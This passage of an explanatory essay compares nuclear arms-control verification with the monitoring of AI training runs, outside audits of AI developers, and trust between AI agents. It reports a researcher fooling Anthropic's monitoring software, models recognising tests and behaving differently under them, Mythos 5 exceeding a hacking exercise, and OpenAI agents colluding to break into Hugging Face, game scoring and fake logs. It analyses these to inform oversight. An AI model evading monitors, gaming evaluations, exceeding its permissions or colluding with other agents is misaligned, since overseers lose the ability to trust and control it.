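The United States and Russia had fewer fears of this kind, because they inspected each other on equal terms and protected their most sensitive designs. The New START treaty, signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023) describes how each side checked the other:

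- Twice a year, they exchanged lists of their missiles, launchers, bombers, warheads and bases.
- Every missile and bomber had its own identifying number, and each side notified the other when it moved weapons.
- Each side could carry out 18 inspections a year on the other's territory.
- As under SALT I, neither could interfere with the other's satellite monitoring.

These checks reinforced one another, because a false entry in Russia's list might have conflicted with a satellite photograph, an earlier notification or an inspector's count. Up to ten of the 18 inspections each year could be at bases with deployed weapons, where inspectors counted warheads as they had under the 1991 START treaty. If 5% of missiles carried more warheads than declared, ten random checks in a year would have a 40% chance of finding at least one of them, and 50 checks over five years would have a 92% chance.

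By 1 February 2023 the United States and Russia had carried out 328 inspections under New START and exchanged 25,449 notifications and 42 sets of data. In its last declaration, for September 2022, Russia reported 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the treaty's limit.

The United States and Russia suspended New START inspections in March 2020 because of Covid-19. When the United States tried to resume them in August 2022, Russia closed all its sites to inspectors and complained that travel restrictions kept its own inspectors out of America, which the United States denied. In January 2023 the United States declared that Russia was breaking the treaty by refusing inspections and meetings. The following month, President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation. His government blamed American hostility over Ukraine but promised to respect the treaty's limits and keep giving notice of missile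 launches.

The United States responded by withholding its own data and later its notifications. Inspectors had not caught either country with too many warheads. The arrangement broke down because the two governments had become enemies over a war the treaty did not cover, and each then used access to pressure the other.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year if the United States did the same. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reports that Washington declined because it wanted a better agreement that included China. Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to avoid drastic steps for six months. China has had little reason to accept limits, since it has just over 600 warheads while Russia and the United States are each believed to have more than 5,000,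 according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026).

The presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their statement set out no steps towards limits, and Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that it gave no timetable. So at the end of 2026, the United States and Russia must rely on spies and on satellite images, which can't show how many warheads a missile carries.

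### Checking a warhead without seeing it

A future treaty might also limit warheads in storage, which New START did not count. Inspectors would need to confirm that a sealed container held a real warhead. Radiation measurements can show this, but they also reveal details of the design.

One answer is an information barrier, a closed box that takes the measurements and displays only a result. The box might test whether the plutonium is weapons-grade and whether it exceeds an agreed amount, then show a green or red light. In 2000, American scientists at Los Alamos demonstrated such a system to Russian officials on a real plutonium weapon component. Britain and Norway later built a simpler one together and rehearsed an inspection using radioactive cobalt in place of the weapon.

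Both countries have to trust the box. The host fears that it might store or leak the measurements, while the inspectors fear that a hidden switch could turn the light green. If the inspectors could take the box home after using it, they could look for a switch, but they might also recover the secret data.

Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way around this problem in 2014. They adapted the zero-knowledge proof from cryptography, in which one person convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Their method compares a warhead with one that inspectors already accept as genuine.

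For example, a host might have two cups of marbles and want to prove that they hold the same number without revealing that number, which is 30. The host secretly puts 70 marbles in each of two buckets. The inspector decides which cup to empty into which bucket, and they count the marbles in each bucket. Both hold 100, so the inspector learns that the cups held the same number, but not what that number was.

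Now suppose one cup is a fake with only 20 marbles. The host can prepare one bucket with 70 for the genuine cup and another with 80 for the fake, but can't control which cup the inspector pours into which bucket.

| Inspector's choice | Total with genuine cup | Total with fake cup |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Genuine cup into 70, fake into 80 | 100 | 100 |
| Genuine cup into 80, fake into 70 | 110 | 90 |

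The host has a 50% chance of escaping in each round. After ten rounds with fresh buckets, the chance of escaping every time is one in 1,024.

With warheads, neutrons take the place of marbles:

1. The inspectors choose a reference warhead, perhaps from a missile they have picked at random, and the host presents another that it says is identical.
2. The host secretly prepares two sets of detectors. Each spot on a detector already has a count that a genuine warhead should bring up to the same total.
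3. The inspectors choose at random which set to put behind which warhead.
4. A beam of neutrons passes through each warhead and adds to the counts. Dense or thick parts let fewer neutrons through.
5. Both sides read the totals. If the warheads match, every spot has about the same total and the image is blank.

Neutron counts vary randomly, and the amount of variation could reveal information. To prevent this, the host gives each spot a random starting count with the right amount of variation. If a spot would receive an average of 300 neutrons, its starting count averages 700. The total then averages 1,000 and typically varies by about 32, as it would if the averages were 400 and 600. The detectors contain tiny droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them, so the two sides can count without trusting any electronics.

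The design protects the secret better than an information barrier because no device records an ordinary image of the warhead. In 2016 Sébastien Philippe and colleagues, including Glaser and Goldston, tested the method on arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes. They could tell matching arrangements from different ones, and the matching ones left no visible pattern. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have tested a different method on mock warheads containing uranium. The published tests have not used real warheads.

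The method also fails if the reference warhead is a fake, because identical fakes will pass. If an honest host places a genuine warhead slightly out of position, the image won't be blank and may reveal part of the design. Nor can the method find a warhead hidden in an undeclared warehouse. The inspectors in South Africa had to check for hidden warheads, and they needed years of records and free access to do it.

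### Watching for large AI training runs

Some researchers now want to apply these lessons to treaties on AI. Reuters reported that after the Shenzhen summit, Trump said he and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, had agreed that guardrails for AI were good. But neither country has agreed to let the other inspect its AI computing.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) sets out a possible agreement between the two countries. Each would declare in advance any AI training run that used more than a set amount of computation on specified chips, and would not carry out a run that large without monitoring. Data centres would keep records that showed any tampering. A joint technical body would compare these with lists of chips and could ask for access if something looked wrong. The agreement would give each country warning of the other's progress without capping it. Daley thinks this could appeal to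 both only if neither expected a temporary lead to become permanent.

A large training run is fairly easy to notice, because it needs thousands of advanced chips and a lot of electricity. But the data centre running it may also serve companies, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. Inspectors who checked its chips, network traffic and workloads could learn how quickly the country could expand its computing in a crisis and where its weak points were.

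Daley therefore proposes a requirement he calls filterability. Inspectors should be able to learn whether a country is complying without receiving its secrets, and the country should be able to verify what they collected and kept. He says nobody yet knows whether this can work against a hostile state.

Researchers have made several proposals for parts of such a system. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting taps on every cable that carries data into or out of a data centre. The taps would compute a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data but doesn't reveal its contents. An inspector could later pick a hash and require the operator to send the original data to a secure facility, which would check that the data matched the hash and complied with the agreement. Extra equipment would remove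 signals hidden in the timing of messages. Cankaya and colleagues have specified this equipment but have not built a demonstration device.

Secure areas on chips could instead prove, for example, that a training run had stayed below a limit, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) judges that they need more research before a treaty could rely on them. Inspectors might also measure a data centre's electricity use. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) examines how much secret work could be done within a declared level of power use, and finds that inspectors could narrow the range of possible amounts by also learning facts such as the chips' clock speed. Each extra fact gives inspectors stronger assurance but also discloses a little more about the data centre.

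AI could make monitoring more effective, but it could also worsen this trade-off and make an agreement harder to reach. Software that spots an illegal training run in monitoring data can also use the data to work out a laboratory's research schedule, especially when combined with satellite images and job advertisements. A government has to consider what a rival's future systems might extract from records it hands over today. Daley expects governments to respond by sharing less. The other side then becomes less certain of compliance and asks for more access, which increases the fear of spying. Opponents at home can use the remaining doubt to demand stricter checks, as they did in the test-ban debates that Gallagher studied.

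Daley supports this argument with history and reasoning, since no such agreement exists to test it. The X-ray scanner at the Soviet missile factory is a partial counterexample, because a better instrument made inspection easier to accept. But the scanner measured one part of a missile as it left the factory, whereas computing records would accumulate for years and describe many activities. The zero-knowledge warhead test avoids this danger by never recording the secret, but designing an equivalent for a data centre whose work changes every day is much harder.

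The amount of computation is also an imperfect measure of what an AI system can do. If training became twice as efficient every year, then after three years a run just under a fixed limit would produce a model that would have required eight times as much computation at the start. Developers can improve a model's results without a new training run by letting it compute for longer when it answers. If inspectors discover an illegal run only after the model has been finished and copied, their warning comes too late to be useful.

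Daley recommends that both countries test monitoring methods together before they negotiate limits, and measure what each method reveals as well as what it detects. Scientists from many countries did something similar for nuclear tests and developed much of the monitoring system for the 1996 test ban, but the work took two decades.

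## AI developers and their models under inspection, 2023 to 2026

The United States and China do not inspect each other's AI computing, but AI developers have begun to let some outsiders examine their work. In July 2023, although no law required it, seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House that independent experts would help test their models before release.

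An inspector can examine a model or the company that built it. Tests of a model, called evaluations, measure what it can do or tends to do. An inspection of the company looks at how it guards the model against theft, whether it would notice the model misbehaving on the company's own computers, and whether it follows its own safety rules. A careful company can still build a dangerous model, and a company whose current model is harmless might not notice if its next one were dangerous.

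### Testing a model and testing its maker

In June 2026 METR (2026), an American nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before its release. METR gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks to find an upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some that had defeated every public model METR had evaluated, and the tasks were too easy to establish that limit. METR thought the model probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but wanted more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic before saying so with confidence.

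In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR inspect them in a pilot study of the risk from AI agents that developers use internally, published as *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). One METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model. According to METR (2026), the researcher disabled or fooled Anthropic's monitoring software with modest effort. METR thought current models would find this very hard, because the researcher had planned it in private notes, and monitors with access to those notes would have caught the researcher almost immediately.

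Testing the model alone could not have revealed this weakness in the monitoring. METR now considers regular assessments of a company more promising than a check on each model at release. A check at release also comes too late to cover the weeks when a developer's staff may be using a new model before the public can.

### What developers disclose

Developers usually publish a system card with each major model, describing the tests they ran and the weaknesses they found. Some go further and write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In October 2025, Anthropic published a similar document, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in the report that there was a very low but "not fully negligible" risk of Anthropic's models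 acting on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe.

Most of this disclosure began voluntarily, and a company can loosen a voluntary policy. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts a dispute over Anthropic's safety policy. An earlier version committed the company to slow down or stop if it could not show that the risks were acceptable. The current version drops that unilateral commitment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility and listed other safety decisions that had cost the company money. Flexibility may well be useful in a fast-moving field, but it weakens the policy as a form of bonding, because outsiders can't rely on a constraint that the company can remove.

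Laws now require some of the same practices. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, though not to hire an outside auditor. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documents and publish a summary of their training data. The Act also requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

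On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents from a developer. If those are not enough, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can ask for access to the source code. It can also require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. A developer that breaks the rules, refuses access or supplies false information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

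### A risk report and its reviewers

Anthropic's second risk report, from August 2026, shows what an outside review can add. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that the document is 186 pages long and that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low".

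Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) breaks the case that risk is "low" into eight claims. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be very good at acting in secret and that the faults it knows about should do little harm. It thinks it is very unlikely to have missed a severe fault that affects everything a model does, given its experience with earlier models and its tests of the current ones. If a model did misbehave, Anthropic expects monitoring and other safeguards to limit the damage in most cases.

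Several layers of protection can make a disaster very unlikely, but only if they don't tend to fail together. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden fault, and a 20% chance that the safeguards would fail to contain it. If the two are independent, the risk is 1%. But a model that can hide a fault from the company's tests may also be good at evading the company's monitors. If the safeguards would fail against such a model 80% of the time, the risk is 4%. Assuming independence here would be similar to the rating agencies' mistake of underestimating how many borrowers would default in the same downturn.

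Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". In a financial audit, this would be like reading the company's accounts and the managers' explanations without writing to the bank or counting the stock. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and its comments changed none of the conclusions.

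Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that the methods behind the low-risk judgement would have detected a higher risk. Anthropic had also removed some examples from the public version, and those examples led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

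Their reason for agreeing is likely to weaken with time. Developers are trying to make their models more capable, so a conclusion that depends on what models can't yet do may need checking again within months. A company's balance sheet also goes out of date, but rarely because the company is spending billions of dollars to change the fact the auditor relied on.

### More access and more redactions

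METR had found similar problems in Anthropic's previous risk report, from February 2026, in which Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion, partly because of later test results, but said it would probably have disagreed if the report had been its only evidence. The report relied partly on a small staff survey, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". One answer can matter in a small survey, and an outsider who saw only the published summary could not have found the error.

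METR got much closer access in October 2026, when Anthropic began giving six METR staff almost the same use of its internal tools and systems as its own risk team has, along with company computers and desks. Anthropic would have no veto over the publication of METR's risk analysis, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026).

METR published two high-access assessments on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR was able to publish this finding even though it was unwelcome to Anthropic.

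METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it listed what it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts who saw it might have reached a different conclusion.

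Anthropic redacted nothing from METR's October review. METR saw far more in November, but readers had to take much of its judgement on trust. Rival states face the same transparency–security trade-off, though here the rivals are commercial developers. Outside experts can't check an evaluator's reasoning if they can't see the evidence, so the evaluator's reputation matters more as its access grows.

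Preparing for an inspection can also help the company being inspected. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during evaluations. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, or records of what a model wrote and did. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic's staff found a fourth incident in a set that the search had missed. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how they then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

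### Which developers stay closed

METR reviews only developers that give it access. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, covers more companies but in less depth. It uses 100 questions to score what each developer has made public about its models, including the data and computing behind them, their risks and how people use them.

| Edition | Developers | Average score | Highest | Lowest |
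| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | 12 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | 33 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40 | 95 | 14 |

Stanford's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) describes the latest result as a significant fall. Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, because Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, changed some of the questions and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. The gap between developers is clearer, with IBM scoring 95 and both xAI and the image company Midjourney scoring 14. According to Stanford HAI, xAI and Midjourney shared nothing about their training data or the steps they take to reduce risks.

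The unraveling that theory predicts has not happened among AI developers. The large American developers mostly scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but have little to gain from a very high one.

Business customers may demand more disclosure than consumers do. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the four developers that sell mainly to other businesses averaged about five times as many points as the other nine on questions about what goes into a model, such as data and computing. A bank or hospital that buys a model may have its own regulators to satisfy, whereas someone who uses a chatbot at home rarely asks where the training data came from. But with only four such companies, IBM's unusual score has a large effect on the average.

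A company may also be open with one outsider and not with another. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists seven companies that submitted their own reports to the index and six whose reports the researchers had to prepare. Anthropic is among the six, although it has given METR unusually close access.

The index measures disclosure and does not verify what companies publish. The same is true of a study by the nonprofit Partnership on AI. It reviewed more than 150 documents to see what 13 developers reported about their models' effects after release, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026). Fewer companies have accepted verification. By the end of 2025, 12 companies had published a policy for managing severe risks from their models, but only four took part in METR's pilot study a few months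 later.

Not all developers agree in full, even when a law backs the request. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that developers could sign to show compliance with the AI Act. Most large American developers signed it, but Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

### Who would audit the developers, and who would pay

Financial auditors can say how much assurance they are offering, and some researchers want AI auditors to do the same. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed four "AI Assurance Levels". At the first and lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and take much of what the company says on trust. At the highest, they monitor the company continuously and could detect an attempt to deceive them. Brundage and colleagues recommended that all leading developers start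 at the first level and that the most advanced soon move to the second. If audit reports stated the level, readers would know whether "the auditors found no serious problem" followed a few weeks of reading documents or a year inside the company.

Amodei proposed in September 2026 that every leading developer give a team of outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's. He compared these evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. Gyges answered in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR had too few staff and was too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR had. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic.

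METR criticized the company in its November review despite these ties. The point about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily and could end it, whereas a bank can't send its supervisors away after an awkward report.

Cotra (2026), who works at METR, thinks talk of auditing is premature. She argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' safety claims are too vague to verify or disprove, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. She wants outside investigators to produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Rival developers could then copy safety methods that work, and other scientists could judge the quality of the investigators' work. The boiler code let two inspectors calculate the same pressure limit, but AI safety has no equivalent formula,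 so an audit still depends heavily on the auditor's judgement.

Donations fund much of METR's work, and noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* notes that METR took no payment for an investigation at OpenAI in August 2026. This avoids the conflict of interest in the issuer-pays model, but donors may not want to pay for permanent teams at every large developer. Developers could easily afford these teams, but they would then be choosing and paying their own inspectors. Another option is to charge developers a compulsory fee that goes to a central fund, which assigns the auditors. The US agency that supervises national banks is already funded by fees from those banks, and the experiment in Gujarat suggests that auditors report more honestly when the companies they inspect can't choose them or set their pay.

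### Models that recognize a test

Even an honest, well-paid inspector will get the wrong answer if a model behaves differently during a test, as Volkswagen's cars did. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave AI models 1,000 transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked them to tell which were which. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the evaluation as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group and 50% for guessing. Newer models are much more capable and may do better.

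Those models were asked directly, but models sometimes raise the possibility of a test without being asked. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that, in about 13% of the transcripts from one set of automated evaluations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had remarked that it might be in a test. A model could also recognize a test without mentioning it.

Models can behave differently when they recognise a test. In another 2025 study, OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research trained models not to break rules covertly or hide information. In their tests, the training cut the rate of such behaviour in OpenAI's o3 from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also mentioned more often that it might be in a test, and the researchers showed that believing this made it behave better. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use.

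A more dangerous model can look safer in testing if it recognizes more of the tests. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an older model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks. It recognizes 20% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, so it misbehaves in 4% of tests overall. A newer model misbehaves in 10% of real tasks but recognizes 80% of tests, so it misbehaves in only 2% of tests overall.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access and without the usual safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) records that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. Newer models behaved better in later tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious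 Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagreed about whether they did so because of better training or because they could tell that they were being evaluated.

METR (2026) had raised the same problem in its March review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement with the report was that the model's awareness of evaluations might have weakened Anthropic's tests of its alignment. In its August report, Anthropic listed among the limits of its analysis the possibility that such awareness was more common than it believed.

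The engineers who exposed Volkswagen tested its cars on the road. For AI models, the closest equivalent is studying records of real use, as Anthropic did when it searched its transcripts. This can reveal what a model did in ordinary work, but it can't safely show how the model would behave given a real chance to cause a catastrophe.

### Agents that studied the scoring

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately during a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety groups, spent six days at OpenAI studying what had happened, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

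The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a board that OpenAI had not authorized, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), by one of the investigators, describes a joint effort over several days to get the scoring system to accept cheating. These agents treated the scoring as another technical problem to solve, whereas a factory that wants to cheat an audit has to find a willing auditor or forge its papers.

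The agents also tried to tamper with logs. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts that the investigators examined were fake. Like financial auditors, investigators of AI agents therefore need outside records, such as logs on separate computers that the agents can't reach.

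## What the record suggests for AI agents that want each other's trust

People have done most of the inspecting of AI so far, but AI agents that work for different owners may also need to check one another. If one company's agent buys parts from another's, each has reason to check whether the other is authorized to make the deal and will honor it when that becomes inconvenient.

### Trading or merging

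In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) compared two AIs with two companies. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because neither knows enough about the other. A merger avoids some of these problems but makes it harder to keep everyone in the larger company working for its owners. Dai thought merging might suit AIs much better than companies, because two AIs could build a third that pursues a compromise between their goals and hand over their resources to it.

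They could find a compromise by using utility functions, which score each possible outcome by how much an agent wants it. In this invented example, the new AI weights both sets of scores equally.

| Outcome | First AI's score | Second AI's score | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| B | 6 | 7 | 6.5 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 5 |

The new AI would choose B. But if the first AI pretended to value B at only 2, B's average would fall to 4.5 and the new AI would choose A. Each AI therefore has a reason to lie about its goals, and neither should agree to merge unless it can inspect the other's goals.

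Dai (2019), in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, drew two conclusions from this possibility. The economist Robin Hanson had argued for preserving today's laws into an age of powerful AI, because AIs that used the law to keep the peace among themselves might also respect people's property. Dai replied that AIs able to merge would not need laws to keep the peace. He also worried about AIs that let people shut them down or change them. They probably could not merge with AIs that refused human control, so they might lose out if merging brings a large advantage.

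Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, doubted that AIs would coordinate so easily. Their goals might be stored in a neural network in a form that is hard to write down. AIs might also break promises more easily than people, because a program may be able to escape punishment by copying itself anywhere, while people have bodies and can't easily hide. And AIs could differ far more than people do in their goals and ways of thinking, which would make them harder to predict.

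Dai answered that two AIs could merge without writing their goals down. They might isolate the parts of their networks that encode their goals and build a successor that combines those goals. If some AIs' goals were too entangled with the rest of the network, he expected AIs with separable goals and nearly the same intelligence to outcompete them by merging. He also argued that designers will be able to try many more kinds of mind than biological evolution has, and will favour those that coordinate well. He conceded that designers might have to settle for minds that coordinate less well to get something else they want.

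This reply works only if an AI can have separable goals without losing much ability. Nobody can yet reliably read a goal out of the networks that run today's agents, and an agent that could show its goals would gain little until others could do the same. Merging would partly answer the worry about broken promises, because an AI that has handed over everything has nothing left to break a promise with. But its partner would have to be sure that it had not kept back a copy of itself or some money. The inspectors in South Africa faced a similar problem with uranium and never proved that none was missing.

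Two AIs might also do better by not merging, even if they can see everything about each other. In Dai's *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, two AIs find a locked safe. Its contents are worth 3 to each of them, and trying a combination costs a dollar that could buy something worth 2. Each is 90% sure that it knows the combination, but they believe in different combinations. Separately, each expects 2.7 from trying. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each combination only about a 45% chance. It would expect 1.35 from trying, which is less than 2, so it would leave the safe alone.

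### Programs that read each other

Agents could also cooperate without merging if they could show how they would act in a particular deal. The standard test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1.

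In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied a version in which each player submits a program that can read the other's program before it acts. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by switching to another program. One of Tennenholtz's programs cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, they get 3 each, and a player who switches to any other program gets at most 1.

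A harmless difference in the code would make two such programs defect. Other programs therefore look for a proof of what the opponent will do. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, discuss one called DupocBot, which cooperates only if it finds a proof, within a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it. Against its own copy this looks circular, since each needs a proof that the other will cooperate. A result in logic called Löb's theorem resolves the problem:

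1. Let p be the statement that DupocBot cooperates with its copy.
2. If a short enough proof of p exists, DupocBot will find it and cooperate, so p will be true.
3. The proof system can prove that step 2 is correct.
4. Löb's theorem shows that a system able to prove "if p is provable, then p is true" can also prove p.
5. A proof of p therefore exists. Both copies find it and cooperate.

The usual form of the theorem doesn't limit the length of proofs, but Andrew Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that two DupocBots also cooperate when proof length is limited, as long as the limit is large enough.

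Analysing an unfamiliar program is much harder in practice. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, recalls a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's code, and the top three ignored the code and played at random. Language models have since made this analysis more practical. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models 239 programs that play repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas and asked whether each would always cooperate with a cooperative opponent for ten rounds. The best model was right about 84% of the time even after the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless one. Today's models may well do better.

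Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had copies of one model write programs to play against each other. They told some copies to maximize their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceivers did not do much better than their opponents. The researchers then calculated what would happen if the more successful types became more common. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over, depending on the starting mix. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, the type told only to maximize its score displaced both.

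Glass tried written strategies instead of code. One player receives 60 units, reads the other player's strategy, and then either keeps all the units or gives the other player half. A language model applied nine strategies to one another. The highest scorer shared with exactly those that would share with it, and the strategy that never shared received a share only from the one that always did. A player gained about five times as much from receiving a share as it lost by giving one, so a cooperative player lost a lot if others misread its strategy.

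In all these experiments, the program or document each player shows also determines its move. This leaves out a large part of the problem, because a real agent could show its partner a cooperative program and then run a different one. Agents' disclosures therefore need verification for the same reason that a company's accounts do.

### What an agent gives up

An agent would give up some performance to win its partners' trust. Records and checks take time, and an agent that acts only through short, readable programs may miss good opportunities. Jensen and Meckling counted such lost opportunities among the costs of bonding.

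Inspection may also expose an agent's secrets, such as its owner's plans and its customers' data. If an agent gives its partner a copy of itself to test, the partner can try thousands of opening offers on the copy and then use the most successful one on the original.

An agent can easily lose its bargaining position in the same way. For example, a buyer's agent might be allowed to pay up to 100 for a part that costs the seller 60 to make. If neither side knows the other's limit, they might agree on 80 and gain 20 each. If the buyer's agent reveals its instructions, the seller can hold out for 99 and leave the buyer with a gain of 1. The buyer's agent would do better to prove only that it has authority to pay the agreed price and will pay on delivery. Arms inspectors used a similar solution, the X-ray scanner that identified a banned missile without revealing much else.

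Another drawback of being able to make believable promises is that an agent that can prove it will keep a promise may also be able to prove it will carry out a threat. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists threats and extortion among the risks of commitment between agents. It also suggests research on monitoring that preserves privacy, which could ease the problem with secrets.

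### When openness starts to pay

Whether legibility is worthwhile for an agent depends on how often its partners require it. Suppose legibility reduces the agent's output by 5% and adds 20% to what it earns from partners that require it. If q is the share of its dealings with such partners, the net gain is 20q − 5 percent, which is positive only when q is above one quarter.

| Share of partners that require legibility | Added output | Cost | Net effect |
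| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 2% | 5% | −3% |
| 25% | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| 50% | 10% | 5% | +5% |
| 100% | 20% | 5% | +15% |

Suppose also that every agent that becomes legible requires its partners to be legible too. If 20% of agents are legible, they lose more than they gain from it, so they give it up and the share falls to zero. If 30% are legible, others join them until every agent is legible. Either outcome can last, even though everyone would be 15% better off if all were legible.

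The spread of ISO certificates showed a similar feedback, and large buyers sometimes sped it up, as Ford and General Motors did when they told suppliers to get certified. Similarly, an AI developer whose agents made up 30% of the market could take the whole market past the threshold by itself if it required all their partners to be legible.

Dai's prediction that agents with separable goals will outcompete the rest is more convincing once the number of such agents has passed the threshold. The first one has no other agent to merge with, so unless separable goals help it in some other way, they put it at a disadvantage to the rest, and it may disappear before enough others join it.

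Agents also differ in what they have to hide. Suppose half of them lose 5% by being legible, and the other half lose 25% because they handle valuable secrets. No agent can gain more than 20% from legibility, so the second half never adopt it. Once the first half have adopted it, they gain 10% and lose only 5%, so they have no reason to stop. Partial adoption can therefore last indefinitely. It persisted among American companies before 1934, when some of the largest and most profitable did without auditors.

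### What silence is worth

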